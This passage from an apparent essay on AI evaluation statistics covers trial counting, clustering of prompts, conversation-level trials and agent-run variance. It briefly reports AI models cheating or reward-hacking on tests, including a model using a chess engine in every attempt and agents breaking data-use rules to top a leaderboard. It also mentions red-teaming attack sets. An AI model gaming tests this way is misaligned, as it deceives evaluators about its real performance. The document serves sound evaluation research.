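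Cheating does seem to cluster by scenario. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports, after a couple of days of tentative testing, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments of another benchmark. Two environments accounted for most of its average cheating rate of about 10%. However, its behavior could still vary between runs of the same environment. In one built to tempt it, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs.

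*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a more extreme case, a chess test in which an Astra model could get help from a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 attempts when the prompt said the test was of "your ability". After Hoang added a definition that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five attempts. The first result is strong evidence that the model nearly always cheats on the original prompt. The second is much weaker evidence about the new prompt, since a model that cheats 40% of the time would have about an 8% chance of not cheating in five attempts.

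### When repeats are worth paying for

The variance of an estimated failure rate has two parts. One comes from the choice of prompts and shrinks only when the tester adds prompts. The other comes from the model's random choice of words and shrinks with every response:

variance = p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) / k

If new prompts take no extra effort to get, for instance because a company can draw them from a large log of customers' questions, one response per prompt is always best. With 300 responses in total, running 300 prompts once each gives a more precise estimate than running 30 prompts ten times each, unless ρ is zero.

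New prompts are often expensive, though. An agent scenario may need a working copy of an office network and a program to check the result. If adding a scenario costs c times as much as running one, the lowest variance for a fixed budget comes from setting

m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose a tester has a budget of 600 runs, and each new scenario uses as much of it as 20 runs. The table gives the effective sample size for two values of ρ.

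| Runs per scenario | Scenarios the budget allows | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.171 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 27 | 46 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 79 | 24 |
| 30 | 12 | 60 | 15 |

With the lower correlation, ten runs per scenario nearly triple the effective sample size. With the higher correlation, two runs are slightly better than one, and ten are worse. A tester who does not know ρ can run a small pilot with two runs per scenario, which is enough to measure how often repeats disagree if the pilot includes some failures.

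The table applies to estimating a failure rate. When a test finds no failures and ρ is unknown, the only safe count of independent trials is still the number of scenarios. A tester who runs 20 scenarios ten times each therefore gives up eight guaranteed trials for a gain that depends on ρ being low.

A developer also needs repeats to find out what kind of failure to fix, because a single failed response could come from a prompt that always fails or from one that fails 5% of the time. Similarly, Haase and colleagues point out that when an experiment on prompt wording collects only one response per prompt, an apparent effect of the wording may be only random variation in the model's responses.

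### Temperature zero and stored responses

If the software calculated exactly the same probabilities each time, every repeat at temperature zero would be a copy of the first response. The correlation between repeats would be 1, and sending a prompt ten times would provide no more information than sending it once. Reusing one random seed for every repeat has the same effect at higher temperatures.

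In practice, repeats at temperature zero sometimes differ. Haase and colleagues attribute this to how the hardware divides up the work and batches requests. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A language model does billions of such calculations for each word, and their order can depend on how many other users' requests share the batch. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

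Differences like these can turn a pass into a failure. Broadwater took 100 responses to each prompt from Gemma 3N, a small Google model. About 5.5% failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. With the larger set of models and prompts, some failures at temperature 0 appeared only after many repeats.

This leftover randomness is a poor basis for counting repeats as separate trials. It depends on how busy the provider's servers are, so the tester cannot redraw it as they could with a random seed. Ten copies of a prompt sent in the same second may share a batch, and traffic during the test may differ from traffic when people use the model. The randomness also matters only for prompts where two possible next words are nearly tied at a point that affects the outcome. A tester working at temperature zero should therefore count each prompt, rather than each repeat, as a trial.

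A cache can remove the randomness at any temperature. Some systems store the response to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so ten responses may be copies of one. Other caches store only the model's intermediate calculations for the prompt, and the software still picks the words anew, which doesn't harm the test. Broadwater checked for duplicated responses and found none. Comparing the texts is a good check for long responses above temperature zero, because they are very unlikely to be identical by chance. It doesn't work for short refusals, which many models word the same way every time.

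### What a report has to state

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model to show how easy it is to lose track of the number of trials. According to the report, on 328 test prompts, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But Anthropic had taken five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the four cases were prompts, not responses.

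The share of bad responses is the more useful figure because users receive responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can work it out from the report. If Anthropic counted a prompt as soon as one of its five responses was bad, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the report, about half the responses to one of the four prompts went wrong. Nearly all the other prompts had no failures, which suggests that failures are strongly correlated within a prompt.

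The ambiguity would have been just as serious with no failures, because 328 trials would then give an upper bound on p of 0.91%, and 1,640 would give 0.18%.

Reporting has not improved much since then. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine documents included the information needed to judge how far the trials depended on one another.

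Kaur proposes a reporting template for tests that find no failures. For the number of trials to be recoverable, the most important entries are:

- what the tester counted as one trial, and how many there were;
- the number of failures, counted in the same unit;
- the number of responses per prompt;
- the intra-cluster correlation, or an upper limit on it.

The temperature, the handling of seeds and any caching should also be listed, because each can make repeated responses copies of one another. Kaur also asks for two confidence bounds, an exact binomial one from the plain counts and one from a method that models the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. Using the effective sample size in the exact binomial method is not a valid substitute, because that method needs a whole number of independent trials.

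When every prompt has the same number of responses, a developer can supply most of this by publishing how many prompts had no failures, how many had one, and so on, which would have taken six numbers for Claude 2. Readers could then calculate the failure rate per response and per prompt, and estimate ρ if there were any failures.

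## Related prompts and fixed benchmarks

Different prompts can share a cause of failure too. A tester with one good prompt often makes twenty more by changing a name, a number or a product. A model that mishandles what these prompts have in common may fail on all of them. Such prompts form a family, the closest equivalent in a language-model test to a factory lot.

### Prompt families as lots

The arithmetic for repeated responses also applies to families of related prompts. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in 5% of families and on no others. A test of 100 prompts has a 0.6% chance of finding no failures if the prompts come from 100 randomly drawn families, but a 60% chance if they come from only ten. The tester can safely count each randomly drawn family as only one trial.

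In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems made by filling templates with new names and numbers. Qiu drew many tests of 100 problems each and compared a small model's scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each test used one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it used ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the model's score on the full set only 51% of the time.

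How much a family of related questions reduces the number of independent trials depends on what the questions share. For the arithmetic templates, the intra-cluster correlation was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates were worth about 13 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial machines, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so about 5,000 questions were worth about 130 independent ones. The correlation is much lower in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu found a typical correlation of 0.03 between tasks from the same project, though 40 tasks from two projects were still worth only about 26 chosen at random.

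Other families of related prompts are not labeled. One author may write every prompt in full, polite sentences. A language model that generates test prompts may keep returning to the same few scenarios, and an attacker who finds a trick that works may write forty variations on it. If all the prompts come from one source, the results can't show how much other sources would differ. Qiu tried to estimate that variation by resampling whole projects within a test. The resulting 95% intervals contained the right score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one.

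### Choosing the grouping

Any two prompts have something in common, so a tester has to decide which shared features matter. As with lots in a factory, this depends on the claim being tested. Suppose customers ask a shop ten kinds of question. If the test covers all ten in the same proportions as customers ask them, the kinds are strata, and the mix adds no uncertainty. If the tester picks three kinds at random and writes prompts only about those, the kinds are clusters, and only three trials are guaranteed to be independent.

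The design effect formula fits any grouping that explains differences in outcomes, so a good fit does not show that problems in a group share a source of failure. MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, has labels for subject and difficulty but no templates. Qiu grouped the problems by these labels and simulated tests that each used 12 of the 35 groups. The scores varied 2.9 times as much as in tests with a fixed mix of subjects and difficulty, close to the 3.1 that the design effect predicted. The extra variation arose because some tests drew harder groups than others, and it disappeared once every test had the same mix. Qiu advises fixing the mix first, then grouping by whatever still varies, such as the template or the original problem behind a set of variants.

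A run with no failures provides no data for comparing ways to group the prompts, but results from earlier models on the same prompts can help. Qiu used results from three earlier systems on SWE-bench to predict how much the variation for a typical new system would increase if the tasks were concentrated on two projects. The median error was 1%, but the correlation differed about tenfold between individual systems.

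Without such data, a cautious tester can take the number of trials to be the size of the largest set of prompts in which no two share a template, an author or a known trick. If four authors each wrote five templates and the tester made ten prompts from each, the test has 200 prompts. It has 20 trials if only prompts from the same template are treated as related, and four if prompts by the same author are too.

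The tester should decide how to group prompts before seeing the results, because the grouping can change the conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why training a model on bad advice about one topic can make it behave badly on others. Nadaf treated a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit, which reduced one set of 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters. In one experiment, a restriction on training made the model less likely to behave badly. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the restriction had no effect, was 0.033 over the 195 identifiers and 0.052 over the 75 clusters. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the measured effect was larger over the clusters.

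In another of Nadaf's experiments, 5,200 judged responses came from eight questions. Nadaf chose the unit of analysis in advance because counting each response separately narrows the interval without changing the estimate, which makes the mistake hard to spot. Some of the paper's analyses still use the 195 identifiers, and Nadaf withdraws one conclusion that holds only at that level.

### Grouping prompts by the similarity of their text

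In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) use a program to find the groups. The program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then merges the closest prompts until a given number of groups remains.

The right number of clusters is unknown, so Llewellyn and colleagues use a Bayesian model that allows for many possible numbers. The prior centres on about half as many clusters as prompts, and the model gives more weight to the numbers that best explain the observed outcomes. It assumes that every prompt in a cluster has the same success rate. The overall rate is the plain average of the cluster rates, so a topic with twenty near-identical prompts counts no more than a topic with one.

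The clustering method was tested on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. Each set had between 36 and 64 prompts, and two small models gave 25 responses to each prompt. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Clustering also reduced the average error of predictions for unseen prompts by 4% to 73%.

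A correction for dependence normally widens an interval, but here the intervals became narrower for all four attacks on both models. In one case, the estimated success rate of an attack fell from 31% to 26%, and its interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The new interval reflects uncertainty about the success rates of the clusters in the benchmark, which can be estimated quite precisely from 25 responses per prompt. It doesn't account for the possibility that another set of prompts would have contained other clusters, so it applies only to the topics in this benchmark.

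Text similarity is also an imperfect guide to which prompts will fail together. A request for a poem about making a weapon and one about evading tax are far apart in topic, but the same trick may defeat the model's safeguards in both. Conversely, adding the word "not" can change a prompt's correct answer while barely moving its embedding. Llewellyn and colleagues acknowledge that success rates may differ within a cluster and suggest relaxing the assumption that they don't. Human labels are imperfect too, since on one of the four attacks they predicted outcomes slightly worse than the text clusters did.

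The method is least useful when every response passes. Merging two clusters then always improves the statistical model's fit, so the data favour a few large clusters whatever the prompts have in common. In the extreme case of a single cluster, the statistical model treats all the responses as independent draws at one failure rate, and a run with no failures looks most convincing under that assumption.

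### A random sample and a fixed list

Many benchmarks are fixed lists of questions that nobody sampled at random from a larger population. A tester can still make a valid statistical claim about the list itself. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the listed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because it includes the uncertainty about which questions were chosen for the list. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

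The success-run bound holds for the average over a fixed list. Let q₁ to qₙ be the model's failure probabilities on the n listed prompts, and let q̄ be their average. If the tester takes one independent response to each prompt, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qₙ) ≤ (1 − q̄)^n.

We can prove this by averaging the pass probabilities two at a time. If two prompts have pass probabilities a and b, replacing both with their average keeps the sum the same and cannot lower the product, because ((a + b)/2)² − ab = ((a − b)/2)², which is never negative. Repeating this step brings all the pass probabilities towards their common average, 1 − q̄, at which the product is (1 − q̄)^n, so the original product cannot have been larger than that. This is the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means.

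So if the model's average failure rate over 59 prompts is at least 5%, its chance of a clean run is at most 4.85%, and often much lower. For example, if three of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, q̄ is 5.1% and a clean run is impossible.

The proof does not require the prompts to be unrelated. Each repeat of a prompt also counts as a full trial, because the list is fixed and only the model's random choices vary. If ten independent responses to each of 59 prompts all pass, we can be 95% confident that the average failure rate over the list is below about 0.5%. For a claim about all the demands in an operational profile, the same 590 responses are guaranteed to be worth only 59 trials, and only if the prompts were a random sample from that profile.

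The result puts no bound on the failure rate for prompts outside the list, because a model that fails on every prompt except those 59 is exactly as likely to have a clean run as a model that never fails.

### When test prompts differ from real use

Drawing prompts at random does not help if the tester draws them from the wrong distribution. Kaur calls the test distribution Q and the deployment distribution P, and shows that a clean run on Q puts no limit on the failure rate under P unless something links the two. Suppose a model fails every prompt in Portuguese and passes all others. If one test prompt in 10,000 is in Portuguese, the model has a 99.4% chance of passing 59 random draws. A company in Brazil whose customers write 60% of their messages in Portuguese would see the model fail 60% of the time.

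Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on how Kaur measured it, but about 0.06 to the real queries. By other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from the real queries.

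Kaur concludes only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, because the real queries came from ordinary users. The benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The comparison also measures the text of the prompts rather than how often a model fails on them, and a model could fail equally often on two very different sets of prompts.

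When a test's prompts are unrepresentative but harder than real ones, a pass is more reassuring only if they are harder in the ways that matter to users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI instead took past conversations with users and had a new model write the next response. For kinds of bad behaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

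### One demand, many wordings

A test can also have the right mix of questions but use wording that doesn't match how users write. Zhao separates how often a demand arises from how users express it. A profile might record that 8% of customers ask for a refund, but those customers use many different words, formats and languages. Suppose a model always handles the tester's tidy wording but fails half the time on informal messages, which half of these customers send. A test that uses only the tidy wording will find no failures, but the model will fail on 25% of customers' refund requests.

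Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed one Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure does not measure how often users would see failures, which depends on the formats they use. Zhao also warns that two prompts with similar embeddings may not express the same demand, and that even if they do, the model may be much more likely to fail on one than the other.

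A tester gets a valid trial by drawing a demand from the profile and then one of the wordings users choose for it, because the two draws together select a prompt from real use. Ten paraphrases of the same demand are a family, and the tester can safely count them as only one trial. If the tester samples complete messages from a log, the users have already chosen the wording, and Zhao cautions against counting that variation again as a separate risk. When nobody knows how often each wording occurs, Zhao suggests reporting the worst result over a range of plausible frequencies.

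### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to sample real traffic, which gets both the mix of demands and their wording right. This requires access to private conversations, and a new product has no traffic to sample. Past traffic also reflects past users, who may differ from future ones. If a few people contribute many similar conversations, each person's conversations may form a family.

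Public data can sometimes replace private logs. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and generated new final responses with five of its models. It then compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in its own traffic. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. Whether that rate applies to another service depends on how closely its users resemble WildChat's.

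Stratifying means dividing demands into classes and giving each its proper share of the test. If the tester draws prompts at random within each class, the inequality for fixed lists applies to the classes as well, so the success-run bound still holds. The cost is that the tester must know the shares, and an error in a small class can be serious. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the effect for systems such as reactor protection. With a clean run, the bound at 95% confidence is approximately the largest value, over all classes, of

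3 × (the class's share of use) / (the number of tests in the class).

The class with the fewest tests relative to its use determines the bound, because any undetected failures might all be in that class. In their example, 3,000 clean tests over five classes support a bound of 0.1%, but one class has only six tests because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the exact bound rises to 4.0%.

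Extra tests can guard against such errors. Adding 300 tests to the small class keeps the bound at or below about 0.22% even if any one class is ten percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 to every class, which makes the test 50% longer, keeps it at 0.1%. A class with no tests adds its entire share of use to the bound.

Reweighting lets a tester use prompts from a distribution that differs from actual use. Zhao describes testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then giving each result less weight to compensate. This works well for estimating a failure rate, but if no trial fails, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are. The tester can still get a bound by showing that no prompt is more than, for example, three times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most three times the rate under the test distribution,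 so 59 trials without a failure support a bound of 15%, and a 5% bound takes about 180. In the Portuguese example the factor is 6,000, so the bound is worthless.

If writing new families takes the most work, the tester should sample families first and add prompts within them only when that makes the result noticeably more precise. In Qiu's arithmetic example, a team that wants a standard deviation of at most four points can use 50 templates with two problems each instead of 100 templates with one. With only 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

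Measuring the correlation in advance can take more responses than the evaluation itself. Qiu's pilot used 2,560 responses to plan an evaluation of 1,600. Such a pilot is worth running if many later tests can reuse the result, and unnecessary if results from earlier models on the same prompts are already available.

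## Conversations, agent runs and adaptive testing

A single prompt and its response make a convenient trial because the tester can start each one afresh. But many uses of a language model involve a series of steps, where earlier steps affect later ones. A customer may argue with a support chatbot for eight messages, a programming agent may edit files for an hour, and an attacker may try one trick after another. The tester then has to decide how much of the interaction counts as one trial.

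### Choosing where a trial ends

In their guidelines for the European Space Agency, whose software may control a spacecraft for years, Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways to produce trials, which they call test runs. The tester can restart the software for every run and let it continue until it fails or reaches a natural end, such as the end of a mission. Alternatively, the tester can start the software once, leave it running for a long time, and treat pieces of that execution, such as single commands, as the runs.

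Restarting gives the more trustworthy predictions. Running continuously is often the only practical way to get the software into the states it reaches in real use, but it makes neighbouring runs alike. Littlewood and Strigini list several causes:

- A failure may leave corrupted data in memory, or be a sign that the data was already corrupt, so the next run is likely to fail too.
- An overloaded computer fails more often, and an overload can outlast a single run.
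- Physical inputs such as temperature change gradually. Once they drift into a range that the software handles wrongly, they tend to stay there for several runs.

If a tester wipes the memory and picks each input separately to remove every such link, the software might face combinations of memory and input that never occur in use. Littlewood and Strigini instead advise choosing stretches of use whose outcomes are independent of each other in real operation, and testing under the same conditions. If software is used only during a rocket launch, the whole launch is one run, however many calculations it includes.

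Their example of a telephone switch, the machine that connects calls, shows how much judgement this takes. Calls are not independent, although a single call looks like the natural run. Each call changes the records of which lines are busy and what customers owe, and a call from one person to another may prompt a call to a third. An event in one town also brings a surge of calls to it. Strictly, the tester would have to draw whole periods of traffic at random from all the places where switches operate.

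Testers avoid this by reasoning about how the switch works. The number someone dials is unlikely to affect whether the next call fails, and most effects of a call fade quickly, so two calls far apart in time are practically independent. Testers can simulate surges and night traffic as separate conditions, each with its own frequency. They can also use a few configurations to represent many locations if the local area code makes no difference. Littlewood and Strigini warn that these are all factual assumptions, which testers often make without noticing. For example, a switch might treat two-digit and three-digit area codes differently.

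Customers of a hosted chatbot share servers, but one customer's question rarely affects another's answer, so separate conversations can usually count as separate trials. Messages within the same conversation are not independent, because each response depends on the messages before it.

### Why a turn is not a trial

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, measured how much earlier messages affect accuracy. They gave eight models 414 tasks in arithmetic, programming, database queries and tool use, both as one complete message and spread over several messages, and scored only the final response. Spreading out the task reduced average accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4%. Accuracy fell further, to 51.0%, when the user added two clarifications that didn't change the task, and to 47.4% when the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it.

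A tester who sent only complete messages would estimate a failure rate of 8% for tasks that fail 45% of the time in conversation. The gap varies by task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost three percentage points on programming but 45 on tool use.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, scored each medical conversation as a single pass or fail. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one, and the user then suggested other wrong answers one at a time. The conversation passed only if the model kept the right answer throughout. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the average pass rate for 17 models was 16.4 percentage points below their accuracy when they saw all the options at once. When the right answer was "none of the above", the gap was 32.4 points.

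Averages for each turn can also mislead because some people stop asking questions sooner than others. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real threads of patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first answer to 64.3 on the second. All 238 threads had a third turn, but only 40 had a sixth, so the later averages describe only the patients who kept asking.

### One billing dispute, one trial

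To test Zhao's example claim that a customer-support model fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations, the tester must define where a conversation begins and ends and what counts as a serious failure. A conversation begins with a new dispute. It ends when the model gives an adequate answer, the model passes the case on (escalation), the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a preset limit. A serious failure might be giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account information, or falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved.

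The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a dispute at random from those that customers bring, with a real or simulated customer who replies as such customers do.
2. Reset everything that would not carry over between customers in real use.
3. Let the conversation reach one of its four endings.
4. Record one verdict for the whole conversation.

If each of the 119 clean conversations that the claim needs contains eight responses, the tester has 952 responses but still only 119 trials.

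The reset has to cover the text of earlier conversations, any memory feature, any files the model wrote, and any simulated customer. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeats its full evaluation with a new environment, a new simulated user and a new agent each time.

If returning customers have a stored history, each trial should be reset to a history drawn from real ones, not to an empty one. Trials can also share retrieved documents. If the company revises its billing policy every month, 119 conversations in one week all use the same version, and a single error in it could affect many of them. The tester can limit the claim to that version or spread the test over several versions.

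When an agent is supposed to carry memory from one episode to the next, a trial must cover the whole series of episodes. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests agents that learn a game over many episodes. It calculates results for each complete series and measures variation between series, not between episodes. By the same reasoning, if an assistant adapts to its owner over a month, a month with one owner is one trial.

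Zhao also requires a rule for unfinished conversations, because leaving them out can badly distort the result. Suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations contain a serious failure. Customers abandon 30 of those conversations, and 70 of the others for unrelated reasons. Dropping all 100 abandoned conversations leaves 10 failures in 900, or 1.1%. The service would seem to meet the 2.5% limit, although its failure rate is 4%.

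Counting every abandoned conversation as a failure gives 11%, which is safe but too harsh. A better rule is to judge what the model said before the customer left, and to count a failure only if the record shows one or is too incomplete to rule one out. The test's limit on conversation length should match the real service's, since a test that stops after five messages will miss a failure that first appears in the eighth.

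### Which way the errors go

Counting turns as trials can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives ten responses in each conversation. In one conversation in ten, it misreads the customer's account and gets all ten responses wrong, and in the rest it makes no errors. Overall, 10% of its responses are wrong. A tester runs six conversations, which produce 60 responses.

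Littlewood and Strigini warn that positive correlation between test runs makes estimates of the failure rate optimistic. Repeated responses to one prompt can have this effect. Suppose a model always answers 10% of prompts wrongly and the rest correctly, and a tester collects ten responses to each of six random prompts. All 60 responses pass in 53% of such tests, and a tester who counts them as 60 independent trials will then report a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the rate of wrong responses, when the true rate is 10%. The estimated rate is still right on average over many such tests, because the tests that find a failure find at least ten.

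Correlation in real use has the opposite effect. Suppose exactly 10% of responses are wrong, and the errors all fall in the same 10% of ten-response conversations. A tester who knows the error rate but assumes that errors are independent would predict that 0.9^10, or 35%, of conversations are error-free, when the true share is 90%.

If there is correlation in both the test and real use, the prediction can be too high or too low. The table shows the tester's estimates of the share of error-free conversations when the true share is 90%.

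| Conversations with errors, out of six | Chance of this result | Estimate from counting responses | Estimate from counting conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 35% | 16% | 83% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 67% |

Counting conversations gives much more sensible estimates, but it also shows how small the test is. Six error-free conversations support only the claim that at most 39% of conversations contain an error.

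In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi find that when failures cluster in operation, assuming independence makes estimates of the time between failures too optimistic. This seems to contradict the second effect above, but Littlewood and Strigini fix the overall failure rate, so clustering only moves failures closer together. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi instead model each run as depending on the one before and fix the chance that a failure follows a success, so clustering adds failures.

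### Agent tasks and failure bursts

For an agent, one trial is the whole task, from the first instruction to the final state of the files, accounts or web pages. A task with 200 actions is still one trial, because an early mistake stays in the agent's context and can lead to more mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. To see how past mistakes affect later ones, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

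Larger models were still affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not. Removing the earlier history also reduced the effect in models that did not reason. The strength of the dependence therefore varies with the agent and its settings, and a tester cannot assume it will be the same for a new agent.

Errors also follow errors in less artificial experiments. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found errors in 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed an error. This difference may be partly because harder problems produce more errors at every step. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers that seven models gave to multiple-choice questions repeated an error already in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models often repeat a tool call that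 has just failed.

Littlewood and Strigini call a series of linked failures a failure burst. Their example is a control program that repeats the same cycle of calculations. After it fails in one cycle, it will probably fail in the next few. They suggest counting the whole burst as one event and predicting how often new bursts begin. If bursts are far apart, their starting times are close to independent.

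What to count also depends on the damage that failures cause. If a satellite loses one valuable photograph in each failed cycle, its operator needs to know the total number of failed cycles. If the first failure ends the mission, only the time to the first burst matters. If the satellite can survive a short burst, the operator needs to know both how often bursts occur and how long they last. *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* (Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues) defines system failure over successive cycles because a system may survive a short burst.

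An agent that answers a company's email around the clock has no natural end to its task. The number of new bursts of bad replies per week shows how often the agent starts to go wrong, and the total number of bad replies shows how many customers this affects.

### How much repeated agent runs differ

Even with a fresh start, an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

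One of the agents, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between repeats on the same 500 tasks. If the tester drew 500 new tasks at random each time, it would be about 2.1 points.

The variation is often concentrated in certain tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *ContractBench* (2026), which controls the clock and every random element of the environment, 25 tasks gave nearly the same result in all three runs, and eight others produced most of the variation.

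Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Three agents, each paired with two models, attempted the task 52 times per pairing. Each run had its own container, an isolated computing environment. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average scores did between the six pairings. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

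Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules about which data the agent could use. Each pairing has 52 trials for a claim about this task, but only one for a claim about programming tasks in general.

### Shared sandboxes, accounts and outages

Runs can also affect one another through the environment. Many testers put agents in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of a computer system, and may reuse it to save time. In Gray Swan's shared-store scenario, for example, the agent deleted a file. If the tester does not restore that file, no later agent can delete it, and all the remaining runs will automatically pass that part of the test.

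Shared accounts can cause the opposite problem. Suppose 20 runs use the same login, and the website locks the account after the fifth. The next 15 runs all fail because of that one lockout. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that a web agent's score from a single run reflects both its ability and the states of the websites it happened to encounter.

Testers can exclude such failures from a claim about the model alone if they wrote the exclusion rule before the test. For a claim about the whole service, they must include the failures and treat runs that share an outage as a cluster. If a service breaks down on one day in 50, a test run on a single day has a 98% chance of missing the problem, even with thousands of tasks. Running one task on each of 59 randomly chosen days would provide 59 trials that include the effect of outages.

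Running each trial in a separate container does not remove this link. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka isolated every run, but they used a hosted service whose load and routing they could not control. They made the 312 runs over two days, so a fault that lasted both days could have affected all of them.

### Long trials and short ones

Whole tasks make realistic trials, but they are slow. If each task takes an agent four hours, 59 trials take 236 hours. Cutting every task into 100 steps would produce 5,900 observations, but they would depend on one another.

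As a compromise, Littlewood and Strigini allow testers to divide a mission into phases and test each phase separately. Suppose a task has three phases, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the chances that each phase passes if the earlier ones have passed. The whole task passes with probability r₁ × r₂ × r₃. If the tester runs each phase 59 times, the chance of no failures is (r₁ × r₂ × r₃)^59, the same as for 59 whole tasks.

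Testing the phases separately therefore supports the same claim in about the same total running time, and the phases can run in parallel. However, each run of a later phase must start from a state that a successful earlier phase would really leave behind, because a tidy starting point made by hand may make the later phase easier.

Longer trials also mean fewer trials, which is risky if some runs are much more likely to fail than others. Littlewood and Strigini describe missions that fall into high-risk and low-risk groups for unknown reasons. A few long tests might all come from the same group by chance.

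*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a possible case of this in a language model with 32 billion parameters. Of 20 long runs, five failed within 25 steps and six ran for 400 steps without failing. If all runs had the same constant failure rate and six of 20 reached step 400, only one or two should have failed in the first 25 steps. The pattern comes from a secondary analysis of few runs and needs replication.

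### Adaptive red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. In adaptive red teaming, the tester studies each response before choosing the next probe. Resetting the model between probes does not make them independent trials, because the tester still remembers the earlier responses.

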